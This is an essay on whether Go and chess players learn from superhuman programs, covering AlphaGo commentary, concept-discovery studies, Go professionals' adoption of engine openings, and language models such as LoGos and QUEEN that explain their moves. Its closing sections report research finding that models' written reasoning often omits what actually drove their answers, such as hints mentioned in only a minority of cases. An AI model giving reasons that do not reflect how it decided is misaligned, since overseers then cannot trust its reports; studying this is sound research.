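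Someone replying to the forum challenge suggested that much of a Go program's judgement might consist of adding up 20,000 features of the board, each with its own weight. There might be no reason for those weights except that they best predicted the winner. A person could understand what a weighted sum is and still be unable to compute this one, or to replace it with anything shorter that worked equally well.

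How much accuracy a player can give up and still win depends on the game. The mate with bishop and knight takes at most 33 moves with perfect play and the rules allow 50, so a simple method can waste 17 moves and still win. Browne had 19 moves to spare against the rook and used them all. Two bishops against a knight can take 66 moves even with perfect play, so a simpler method has no moves to spare if the 50-move rule applies. In a full game of Go, the programs' superiority may come from thousands of small improvements over human judgement. A professional who learned only the largest of these might get stronger without coming close to the program.

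Nobody knows whether any method of playing whole games at superhuman strength lies inside the human window. A complete table is infeasible for chess, which has about 10^50 positions by the estimate that van Emden and Vellino use. AlphaGo Zero's network with its search is far smaller than such a table, but a person could not carry out its calculations and would learn almost nothing from reading its numbers.

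### Commentators on machine games

In May 2017 DeepMind published 55 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. The Chinese professional Shi Yue said they were how he imagined games from far in the future. Michael Redmond studied them almost nonstop for four months and released a video commentary on one game each week. According to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans*, one of his greatest difficulties was attaching stories to the moves. He said many players gave up on the openings because "it's so hard to try to attach a story about what AlphaGo is doing."

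This is good evidence that commentators rely on stories, but it doesn't support the argument based on programs learning without human concepts. The games came from the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Ke Jie. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, that version began its training with human games, though players still found its moves alien.

AlphaGo had been easier to follow when it played Ke. Will Lockhart, who co-directed a documentary about Go, said that in those games AlphaGo seemed to be "inevitably marching toward victory" while Ke seemed to be punching a brick wall. Its games against itself looked to him like sword-fighting on a tightrope. One reason may be that a human opponent tries the ideas a human spectator would try, so the spectator sees why they fail. When AlphaGo plays itself, both sides avoid those ideas, so the spectator never sees them refuted.

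Redmond thought that people know more about the corners and sides, while AlphaGo had less of that bias and could play impressive moves in the centre. A general remark like this can help a player see what to look for, but it doesn't tell her which central move to choose. By October 2017, professionals had also been trying AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasions in tournaments, without consistent success. They may not have known how to follow the move up.

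Redmond suspected that AlphaGo made mistakes too, especially in corner sequences that people had analysed for generations. A commentator who assumes that all of a strong program's moves are good will find a purpose for the mistakes as readily as for the brilliant moves. If she explains both equally well, her explanations can't help readers tell the mistakes from the brilliant moves.

For chess, the fullest human account is *Game Changer* (2019) by grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Woman International Master Natasha Regan. They studied many of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish and organised their findings by theme. For example, AlphaZero often pushes the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king, and it gives up material to restrict the opponent's pieces. Strong players can recognise these themes and try them in their own games, so the book helps them find moves.

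It is less clear how well the themes account for AlphaZero's choices. Chess writers choose striking games, and a theme that fits 20 brilliant wins may also fit many positions in which the program did something else. To find out, someone could collect all the positions in which AlphaZero could have pushed its edge pawn, hide the moves it played, and ask readers of the book to predict them. If they did no better than equally strong players who hadn't read it, the theme would be a good description of some memorable games but would do little to account for the program's choices.

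Some researchers have proposed that Go players treat an engine's output as experimental data and work out the explanations themselves. A player reviewing a lost game first writes down a hypothesis, such as "I lost because my group on the left was weak", and only then turns on the engine. She can add a stone to strengthen the group and see how much the engine's estimate of who will win changes. If the estimate barely changes, she was wrong about the group. On this view, a plan is like a scientific theory because it gives meaning to individual moves and the opponent tries to refute it.

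Committing to a hypothesis in advance is a sensible guard against explanations invented to fit the answer. A player who only wants to improve can use this method without knowing how the network works. But it tests her ideas about the game without showing why the engine prefers a move, and the engine's errors can make the test misleading. If the weak group were a large ring, for example, KataGo might wrongly evaluate it as perfectly safe.

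### Human intuition

It would be unfair to expect better explanations of programs' strategies than of people's. Nextgov's report on AlphaGo retells the story of a famous game of 1835, in which the Japanese master Honinbo Jowa came from behind with three moves so surprising that, according to legend, ghosts had shown them to him. The legend doesn't help anyone find such moves.

In the discussion with Fairbairn, another player imagined a boy of 15 who beats every professional for the next 60 years but can say almost nothing useful about how he does it. People would still study his games and argue over what his moves meant. Real masters can explain more than that, but they also judge many positions at a glance and look for the reasons afterwards. The Ljubljana group had to ask experts to comment on single positions because experts find it hard to describe a whole checkmate procedure, even one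 they can play.

A master has a great advantage as a teacher because she can ask what her pupil was thinking and answer in terms the pupil already knows. But the program is a better subject for checking whether an explanation is faithful, because a researcher can give it a thousand versions of a position, each with one stone moved, and its earlier answers will not affect its later ones.

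## Whether people have learned from the machines

A player might learn from a stronger program in three ways. She can copy its moves, which helps only when she meets the same situation again. She can learn a concept and apply it in positions she hasn't seen the program play. Or she can understand its play well enough to explain when and why an idea works or fails. Any of these would improve her results, so results alone don't show which kind of learning took place. The evidence comes from one experiment with chess grandmasters and from records of professional Go games before and after AlphaGo, and most of it consists of results.

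### Looking for concepts without names

A probe can find only a concept that a researcher has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find chess concepts that people did not yet have, so in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* they started from AlphaZero's choices. In any position, its tree search selects one line of play and rejects others. If these choices have a consistent basis, something in the network's activity should differ between the selected line and the rejected ones.

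The team looked for a vector v, a list of weights that turns a layer's activity into a score for each position, just as a probe's weights do. The score had to be higher along the chosen line:

v · zₜ⁺ > v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the layer's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is its activity after t moves of a rejected one. Many vectors can meet these conditions. The team picked the one whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, because they wanted a concept to contain nothing irrelevant and this method usually leaves most weights at zero.

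Suppose a layer had only three numbers:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | 4, 1, 6 | 4, 3, 2 |
| After two moves | 5, 4, 7 | 6, 2, 3 |

The third number is higher in the chosen line both times, so a positive weight on it alone is enough to distinguish the chosen line from the rejected one. The second number is lower in the chosen line after one move and higher after two, so no weight on it alone can do this. A real layer has thousands of numbers, and many of them will differ by accident. The team therefore added more rejected lines that branched off from the chosen one a move or two later, and ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

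A concept found this way gives a reason for a sequence of moves, so it is closer to a plan than "king safety" is. It still contains nothing about what either player believes.

Schut and colleagues then applied two filters, starting with teachability. For each vector, they collected prototypes, meaning positions whose best continuation fits the concept, and used them to train another AI agent that hadn't learned the concept. They kept the concept if this training made the agent improve faster at similar positions. Prototypes for a random vector should produce no such improvement.

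The second filter was novelty. The team fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games into the network and counted the independent directions in which its activity varied. In the last main layer and in the layer that produces the policy, AlphaZero's games had more directions, although the positions were, by the same measure, less varied than the grandmasters'. The team kept only concepts with information that was in the activity for AlphaZero's games but not in the activity for human games. This tests what people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents it. A grandmaster might have thought of an idea but never had the chance to use it, or decided against it.

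### Two positions

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks stand ready to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to reorganise, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A player who sees the game as the story of an attack has a reason to reject the queen move, like Rowson's player who refused to exchange queens.

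In another position, White moves a bishop to g5 on move nine (9.Bg5), provoking Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6. White normally then has to spend another move on the bishop, and beginners learn not to move the same piece twice in the opening. In exchange for the lost time, White gets a permanent change in Black's position. The pawn can't go back to guarding g6, and if White later puts the bishop on e3 and the queen on d2, both will aim at h6.

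Copying 9.Bg5 would be useless in most games, because the pawn move it provokes often helps Black. A player could, however, reuse the judgement about when provoking that move is worth the time. Strong players already know that provoking a weakness can be worthwhile, so the concept is partly familiar to them. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas and apply them in positions where doing so goes against human principles. They suggest that people learn which ideas belong with which kinds of position, while AlphaZero formed its own associations. They also say that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. For example, they could describe the concept behind the queen's retreat to c1 only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

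### What the grandmasters learned

Four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, took part in the experiment. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles built from the prototypes, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the results as percentages, which are consistent with 12 puzzles per set for three players and 16 for the fourth.

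| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, although the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles in the last set were new, so nobody could have raised their score by remembering AlphaZero's earlier answers. This makes the study the best evidence that people can learn something general from a self-taught program.

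The lesson may not explain the improvement. The second set may have been easier, and with so few puzzles, two or three easy ones would make a large difference. If the sets were equally hard and the lesson had no effect, four independent players would all improve at most one time in 16, which is unlikely but not enough to rule out chance.

The players might also have learned something much cruder than the concepts. The puzzles came from positions in which AlphaZero plays differently from how people usually do. After seeing a dozen solutions, a grandmaster could notice that the natural attacking move was usually wrong and start looking for a quiet alternative. That would raise their score even if they didn't understand the idea behind a particular puzzle.

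The preprint describes no human control group, although the AI pupil's training included a comparison with random vectors. Some grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about unrelated concepts before taking the same final test. They would have had as much practice and as much warning that the answers would be strange, so any extra improvement among those who studied the tested concepts would have to come from the concepts. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, because its answers were treated as the correct ones. Nobody tested whether the players won more games afterwards.

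The lesson consisted of moves, with no explanation in words. Schut and colleagues relied on top players' ability to see what several examples have in common, and a club player would probably need more help. They thought other fields might need a new language to convey such concepts. So if the players did learn new concepts, they did it without anyone telling them a story. They may have made up stories of their own, and their comments indicated that they followed and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

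### Seeing the moves and seeing the variations

There is much more data on Go, but no experiment. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) made use of the two stages in which professionals got access to AI. From March 2016 the players could study AlphaGo's published games, but not the program itself. From October 2017 they could download Leela Zero, which could analyse any position, list several candidate moves, estimate the chance of winning after each and show how play might continue.

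The study covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. For each one, Leela Zero picked its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The researchers then subtracted the estimate for the human move from the estimate for Leela Zero's. If Black's estimated chance is 56 per cent after Leela Zero's move and 52.5 per cent after the human move, the human move loses 3.5 percentage points, which was about the average loss per move.

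In the year and a half when Go professionals had only AlphaGo's games to study, their moves hardly improved. They improved markedly once engines became available, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. Moves 51 to 140 were about as good as before.

Military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they are 29, and players in the army had neither the time nor the computers to study with engines. Their opening moves did not improve. Relative to them, the other professionals reduced their average loss by 0.28 points after October 2017. In the earlier period the difference was 0.08 points and could easily have been due to chance. Players who served before AlphaGo appeared got no worse, so army life alone does not seem to explain the result.

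Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from seeing an AI's reasoning, not merely its actions. But the engines displayed candidate moves, percentages and variations, which can prove that a move is bad without giving a reason that a player could apply to another position. Engines also corrected a player's own mistakes immediately and as often as she wanted, which AlphaGo's published games could not do. More practice with better feedback could explain the improvement even if nobody learned anything about the program's reasoning. Some of the improvement may also be a delayed response to AlphaGo's games, since new openings take time to study and try out.

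The measure also doesn't distinguish copying from understanding. The same researchers applied it to a 13-year-old professional who later confessed to using a program during an online match in September 2020. In the first 50 moves of that match she lost an average of 1.02 points per move, compared with 2.35 in her other games. They rightly present this as a sign that the measure works, but if copying can produce such a good score, a good score alone isn't evidence of understanding.

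### The first 60 moves

Two of these researchers later studied a longer record with a larger team. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), by Shin, Kim and colleagues, used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The study covered only the first 60 moves of each game, because the earlier work had found the improvement there.

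They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. These novelties began to come earlier in the game, and they improved more than other moves did. The table shows the estimated quality of each kind of move, in percentage points of winning chances, relative to ordinary moves before the change. The estimates are sums of coefficients from the researchers' regression, which controls for differences between players and between stages of the game.

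| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AI, new moves were worse on average than ordinary ones. Afterwards, they were almost as good. This doesn't establish that novelty caused the improvement, and the researchers leave that question open.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, told Scientific American that he expected people to build on such discoveries and "massively increase their potential". A competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale read the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

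### Have professionals only memorised more?

tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, argues that professionals have simply memorised the engines' favourite corner sequences. Such sequences fill much of the opening. The blogger reckons to make no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game, and considers the later ones much more important.

Shin and colleagues had foreseen the objection. About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, and when the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. But an opening position often has ten or more moves of nearly equal value, and players who study with an engine learn several of them. If a player chose the engine's third choice from memory, this method would still count the move as her own thinking.

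The researchers next argued that nobody could have memorised answers for positions that had never occurred. By move 21, 99 per cent of games differed from every earlier game, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too. tuesdaybornwhale replies that this way of counting suits chess, where players memorise whole positions, but not Go, where they memorise corners. In one of the blogger's practice games, the sequence was new by move 7, according to a database of 80,000 games, but up to move 36 both players had made only moves memorised for that part of the board.

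This is a strong reply. If players used only 20 corner sequences, they could fill the four corners in 20⁴, or 160,000, different ways, not counting different orders of play. Almost every game would be new as a whole, even though players would recognize the sequence in each corner.

Shin and colleagues also found improvement in the moves that professionals made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's first choice. Here too the opponent may only have switched to another well-known sequence, so the professionals could have answered from memory. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, as if they had been available before 2016. The increase in novelty hardly changed, which suggests that players were not merely replaying whole openings from engine games. But a new combination of copied corners would still count as new, so memory could explain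 this result as well.

These tests can't show whether professionals learned ideas as well as sequences. The middle game is a better test, because groups interact there and memorised corner sequences are little help. Shin, Kim and Kim found no improvement in that part of the game.

That finding is less conclusive than it looks. The records end in March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero's release. Measuring mistakes by lost winning chances may also hide some progress. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, reducing White's compensation for moving second from 7.5 points to 6.5 lowers White's winning chances on an empty board from 60 per cent to 44. A one-point mistake can therefore lower a player's winning chances by 16 percentage points in a close game, but hardly changes them in a game that is already decided. If professionals now make fewer errors in the opening, more of their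 games should still be close at move 60, and each later mistake will reduce their winning chances more. Players who had become slightly better at the middle game could therefore look no better. Measuring mistakes in points on the board instead would show whether this happened.

### A smaller stock of openings

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) recorded the first eight alternating moves in each corner of nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. Before the first strong engine became public in February 2017, professionals used a wide range of these corner patterns, and the popularity of each changed slowly. Then most of the previously popular patterns rapidly disappeared. The new most popular pattern had almost never occurred before 2017, but it soon accounted for 18.7 per cent of the total.

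For 15 years, the four most common patterns of each year had made up between 8 and 13 per cent of all those played. Their share then rose to as much as 37 per cent. The researchers also used an index that adds up the squares of the patterns' shares. If 200 patterns are equally popular, the index is 200 × (1/200)², or 0.005, and if only 20 are, it is 0.05. The index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, so the variety in professionals' play fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally common patterns to about 20.

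The new patterns are fairer to both sides than the old ones, by an engine's estimates. Professionals also spend less time on them and save that time for later stages, which they can't prepare for. This fits the memorisation hypothesis well. It also suggests that memorising can help with more than the opening score, because it leaves a player more time to think when she has to.

The strongest players changed the most. In 2021, the ten leading patterns accounted for 66.8 per cent of the patterns begun by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those begun by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because engines don't provide reasons for their choices, a player needs considerable skill to work out why a pattern is good and how to continue it correctly. This is plausible, since professionals in 2017 had trouble following up AlphaGo's 3-3 invasions. However, the figures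 show only who adopted the patterns. Top players may also have studied more or had better computers, and they had no human teacher stronger than themselves.

The study had no comparison group, but the sudden change after years of stability makes another cause hard to believe. The claim that professionals copied the engines' corner play is about as certain as any in this field.

### The whole board

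Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about later stages of the game in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They measured how much the unsettled parts of a position depend on one another over the first 200 moves. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point, placed an extra stone at random and noted how the estimates changed. If the stone altered the prospects of two groups together, they linked those groups, with stronger links for larger joint changes and closer groups. They linked groups to disputed areas in a similar way.

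Their measure of "tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which increases when many parts depend on each other. Two groups joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w, while three groups all joined to one another by links of that strength have a tension of 2w. A player who settles a weak group removes its links and lowers the tension.

Professional games from 2016 onwards have more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and are closer to games by Leela Zero. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that players have learned from AI to leave more of the board unresolved instead of simplifying too early. They point out that general improvement can't explain this, because tension falls as rank rises among human players. Beginners' games have the most tension, since beginners fight at close quarters and leave weak groups everywhere.

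If they are right, people have adopted a general way of playing that can't be memorised as a sequence. The timing complicates this, because tension began to rise around 2008, when programs were still far weaker than professionals, and professionals had little to learn from them. Tension rose to its peak in the four years from 2016, so AlphaGo may have accelerated a change that was already under way. Memorised openings could also contribute, if the patterns engines play most often leave corners unsettled and the consequences last into the middle game.

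In balanced positions, professionals made errors steadily more often through the late middle game, while engines still seemed to make few. People may have learned to reach the kind of position that programs play well without learning to play it as the programs do.

### What players say

Professionals describe changes beyond new openings. After his match with AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said it had made him question human creativity and wonder whether the moves he knew were right. In 2026 the leading Korean player Shin Jin-seo said he wanted to play Go he can explain. This suggests that studying with an engine doesn't routinely give players explanations, and that he thinks mastery involves more than finding the best move.

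tuesdaybornwhale describes a constant temptation to stop thinking when the engine is on, but also knows particular players who have clearly used AI to improve. An old acquaintance, once weaker than some of the blogger's students, reached the highest rank on a Go server and explained in detail how AI had made him better. According to the blogger, his games showed that he was cheating in every one of them. The blogger thinks such players still believe they are making their own decisions and learning from them, so a player's sincere report that she has learned from a program is not enough to show that she has.

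In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one. He had a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and the two sides did not have equal time.

The handicap implies that KataGo is stronger than Shin, since players use handicaps to make a contest between unequal opponents fair. The result is therefore not proof that the best human has caught up, or nearly. White usually receives about seven points for moving second, which covers half the difference between moving first and moving second. An extra move at the start is therefore worth about 14 points, a very large lead between strong players. If White also gave up the usual compensation, as is common in handicap games, Shin's head start was about 21 points.

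A more cautious reading is that the match estimates how much stronger KataGo is than Shin. Shin could compete evenly when given two stones, so the difference is very roughly two stones under those time limits. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, because a player with a 30 per cent chance of winning each game would still win at least two of the three about 22 per cent of the time.

Neither reading shows much about what Shin learned from programs. We would need to know how the best player of 2015 would have done against the same KataGo on the same terms, and no such match took place. A win can also come from a narrow trick, as it did for the people who learned to trap programs with rings of stones. Shin's moves in the three games, and his account of why he chose them, would be better evidence than the score.

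### Copying, concepts or understanding

There is overwhelming evidence that professional Go players copy AI openings. The evidence that people have learned new concepts from the machines is weaker. The four grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study did better on positions they had not seen, which copying can't explain, but they gave 11 more correct answers in total, and the study had no control group. The change in whole-board tension may be a second case of people learning a concept, if AI caused it.

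Understanding is harder to establish, because none of these studies asked players to say when an idea fails. To test it, a researcher could take a corner pattern that professionals have adopted from the engines and add a stone elsewhere on the board that makes it a mistake. Before seeing any engine's answer, players would say whether the pattern still works and which feature of the position determines that. The researcher could then change only that feature and ask again. A player who had only memorised the pattern would often keep recommending it, while one who understood it would change her answer in the right cases and for the right reason, whether or not she could turn that reason into a story.

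## Programs that give their reasons in words

KataGo and AlphaZero output numbers, so anyone who wants reasons for their moves has to infer them. A language model, a network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, can state reasons in words. Researchers have recently trained language models that play Go or chess well and write several paragraphs about each move. These models could make a machine's strategy easier to explain, but only if the reasons they give are true and are related to why the model chose the move.

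### How LoGos learned Go

In *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on KataGo's evaluations and on explanations from Go books. The model learned to predict almost perfectly how the board would look after a move, but teaching it to play took so many resources that they didn't test it in games. They scored its explanations by how much wording they shared with human explanations, which doesn't show whether an explanation is correct.

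Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, got much further with a model called LoGos. They had the Go engine KataGo analyse ten million positions from games by professionals and top amateurs, and put each analysis into a fixed template: whose turn it is, how play might continue for a few turns after each of several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the best move. LoGos also learned from 100,000 comments by professionals and strong amateurs, and it learned to reason at length from long worked solutions to problems in mathematics and programming.

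In the next stage, reward training, LoGos wrote 16 answers for each position, each ending in a move and an estimate of the chance of winning. An answer earned up to 1 point if it gave KataGo's first choice, up to 0.8 for the second or third, up to 0.6 for the fourth to tenth, and 0.1 for any other move in the right format. Training then made answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. The reasons LoGos gave for a move did not affect the score, even if they were false.

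On a test of 1,000 positions, LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6 per cent of the time. A network that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8 per cent, and one that imitates beginners scored 67.4 per cent. Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a professional level. However, the test is lenient, since even the network that imitates beginners passed about two-thirds of the time, and a player who chooses an acceptable move nine times in ten can still lose the game because of the remaining moves.

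In a game against another Go program, LoGos was well ahead for 160 moves, then lost its lead over the next 40. At one point it wrote that it needed to respond to Black's challenge, and answered nearby when a move elsewhere was better. Ma and colleagues attribute such mistakes to its input, a list of all the moves so far, because LoGos tracked the board less reliably as the list grew. When they trained a version that also received the current board, its accuracy stayed high beyond move 200.

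Writing out an analysis seems to help a language model choose a move. When the researchers replaced the template with bare moves, a smaller version of LoGos stayed below 50 per cent even after reward training, compared with 88 per cent with the template. But the template consists mostly of variations and percentages, so the result is evidence that writing out calculations helps and does not show that stories help.

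### What LoGos writes

The reasoning that Ma and colleagues print, translated from Chinese, is surprisingly theatrical. LoGos describes itself waving a fan, sitting upright in alarm, and addressing its opponent as "White-san". Apart from these theatrics, the reasoning compares two moves, gives a line of play for each, and picks the one with a 58.9 per cent chance of winning over the one with 54.8 per cent. Ma and colleagues describe the chosen move as the only correct one.

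In another sample, Black has opened in the upper right corner and LoGos compares three replies for White, all with a 52.3 per cent chance of winning. It chooses the lower left corner and gives as its reason the principle "corners first, then sides". But all three replies are in corners, so the principle is no reason to prefer one of them. LoGos also describes one reply as attaching, which normally means playing directly against an enemy stone, although the only stone on the board is 12 lines away. This may be a translation error.

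Amateur players judged 226 of LoGos's answers, marking the move and the explanation separately.

| | Move correct | Move wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation correct | 121 | 4 |
| Explanation ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Explanation wrong | 37 | 3 |

LoGos found a correct move in about 96 per cent of cases but explained only a little over half of its moves correctly. The move was correct in 37 of the 40 cases with a wrong explanation, nearly the same proportion as in the 125 cases with a correct one. If LoGos's reasons determined its moves, wrong reasons should often have led to wrong moves. This is weak evidence, because there were only eight wrong moves in total and some of the wrong explanations only misused a term, such as calling a one-space jump a knight's move. Many of the ambiguous explanations were too general to be wrong, such as a claim that an opening move establishes "strong positional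 influence".

### Life-and-death problems

Reasoning about a small part of the board is easier to check. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 600 problems in which the player has to kill a group or save one. The models either chose the first move from four options or had to find it themselves. For comparison, the researchers ran KataGo and a tree search with no neural network, letting each look ahead 200 times per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct first moves.

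| | Easy, four choices | Easy, open | Hard, four choices | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 80 | 65 | 33 | 19 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52 | 28 | 34 | 4 |
| Unguided search | 33 | 5 | 22 | 1 |
| KataGo | 97 | 49 | 58 | 43 |

Gemini beat KataGo on easy open-ended problems, possibly because KataGo tries to win the whole game and so may prefer a move elsewhere when its choices aren't limited. On hard problems with four choices, Gemini did little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Bai and colleagues also tried LoGos, but left it out of their analysis because it often carried on with the game or played elsewhere instead of solving the problem. Although LoGos matches programs that imitate professionals on ordinary moves, it can evidently be unreliable when it has to work out whether a group lives.

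The researchers turned each model's written reasoning into a tree of the moves it considered. They scored each tree out of 100, with half the score for spending little effort on wrong first moves and half for reaching the right one early. On easy open problems, Gemini scored 46.6, KataGo 53.3 and the unguided search 13.1. On hard ones, Gemini fell to 15.4, barely above the unguided search at 13.4. Kimi-K2.5 wrote about 12 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 on the hard open problems but solved slightly fewer. These trees describe only what the models wrote, and for Gemini the researchers had only a summary of its reasoning.

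In a smaller test, the researchers rotated the board 180 degrees and asked for just the letter of the answer. The models chose the equivalent move only 60 per cent of the time. A reason such as "this point gives the group its second eye" remains true when the board is rotated, so the models' choices must often have depended on something else.

### Language models at chess

General language models have become respectable chess players. In December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) reported that, of the models it tested, only OpenAI's o3 played better than the average chess.com user. By October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated ratings of 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol on the scale used by the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Each estimate rests on 32 games, and the newer GPT-6 Astra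 wasn't tested. There appear to be no comparable ratings for the 2026 models in full games of Go.

A language model's design does not prevent it from playing much better than this. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a language model trained on chess data that has an estimated rating of 2630. The difficulty is combining such strength with useful explanations.

Bhaskar and colleagues tried this with QUEEN, a system that connects a small language model to the network of Leela Chess Zero, so that the language model can draw on the activity of Leela's layers as it writes. QUEEN first learned to answer factual questions about positions, such as which pieces could give check, and then trained on explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol. In each of seven further rounds of training, it picked three promising moves in a position and explained the position after each one. Another language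 model combined the three explanations into an account of which move was best and why. QUEEN then trained on the accounts that passed a check by Stockfish. AlphaGo Zero similarly improved by learning from the results of its own searches, but QUEEN's results were in words.

QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's. Without the connection to Leela, an early version's rating fell from 1782 to 514. QUEEN remained weaker than the Leela network, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words.

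The program did not need human-sounding explanations to improve. In another version, the researchers replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations with template sentences based on Stockfish's old scoring formula. This version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, while the original reached 2346 in the same number of rounds.

QUEEN's explanations were weaker than its play. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61. A model may favour its own style, but Gemini also scored well above QUEEN. Stockfish checked the moves but not the explanations, and Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that when QUEEN described a fork or a pin that wasn't on the board, the mistake could survive the combining step and become part of its training.

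### Commentary guided by an engine

Another approach is to have a language model comment on moves it did not choose. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used Leela to guide the comments of GPT-4o, a language model that was poor at chess. They trained a probe on Leela's activity for each concept on a list, such as king safety, and compared the probes' scores before and after a move. If the score for king safety changed most, they told GPT-4o that the move mainly affected king safety, so it could write about that.

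Five chess players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.36 for correctness on its own, 0.43 when it also received an engine's evaluation, and 0.60 when it received the concepts as well. Comments by users of an online chess forum scored 0.62, but the raters found them less relevant and less complete than the guided ones. With guidance, the share of comments that mentioned illegal moves or pieces that weren't on the board fell from 46 to 20 per cent, but the share with mistakes about long-term advantages stayed at 28 per cent.

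These comments can be correct and useful, but they don't explain why the player chose the move. The moves came from people's games on the forum, and the probes showed how each move changed the position as Leela represented it. A player may have attacked a knight and weakened the enemy king by accident.

### Whether the reason caused the move

QUEEN and LoGos do choose their own moves, so it makes sense to ask whether their explanations are faithful, and there are several reasons to doubt it. In the sample that Bhaskar and colleagues print, QUEEN names the best move near the beginning and then discusses it. A language model writes from left to right, so the discussion after the move cannot have influenced that choice, though training on such discussions may have improved QUEEN's judgement in general. Even when the reasons come first, the move may in effect be fixed before the network writes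 any of them.

Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN was only reporting Leela's top move and adding a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 54 per cent of the time. So it doesn't just copy Leela, but it could still choose a move first and justify it afterwards.

The direct test is to alter or remove a stated reason and see whether the move changes. In the example with the fan, a researcher could swap the two percentages in LoGos's text and let the program continue writing. If it still chose the first move, the percentages were not its reason. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Bhaskar and colleagues report such a test in the main text of their papers.

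Researchers have tested outside games whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

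In chess, the closest thing to such a test is Parfenova's *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026). She had GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly weak model, solve endgame puzzles and explain its moves. She then deleted every mention of the move from each explanation and asked a second model to guess the move. An explanation that gives the real reasons for a move should make it easier to guess. The table shows how often two models guessed correctly on their first attempt.

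| What the second model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| The position and the full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |
| The position and the explanation without the move | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| The position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Without the name of the move, the explanations were almost useless. The second models may have been part of the problem, since they often named no move. The deletions probably also removed some genuine reasons. When GPT-4.1-mini guessed from its own explanations in a larger set of puzzles, it was right nearly 40 per cent of the time, but it may have just chosen the same move again.

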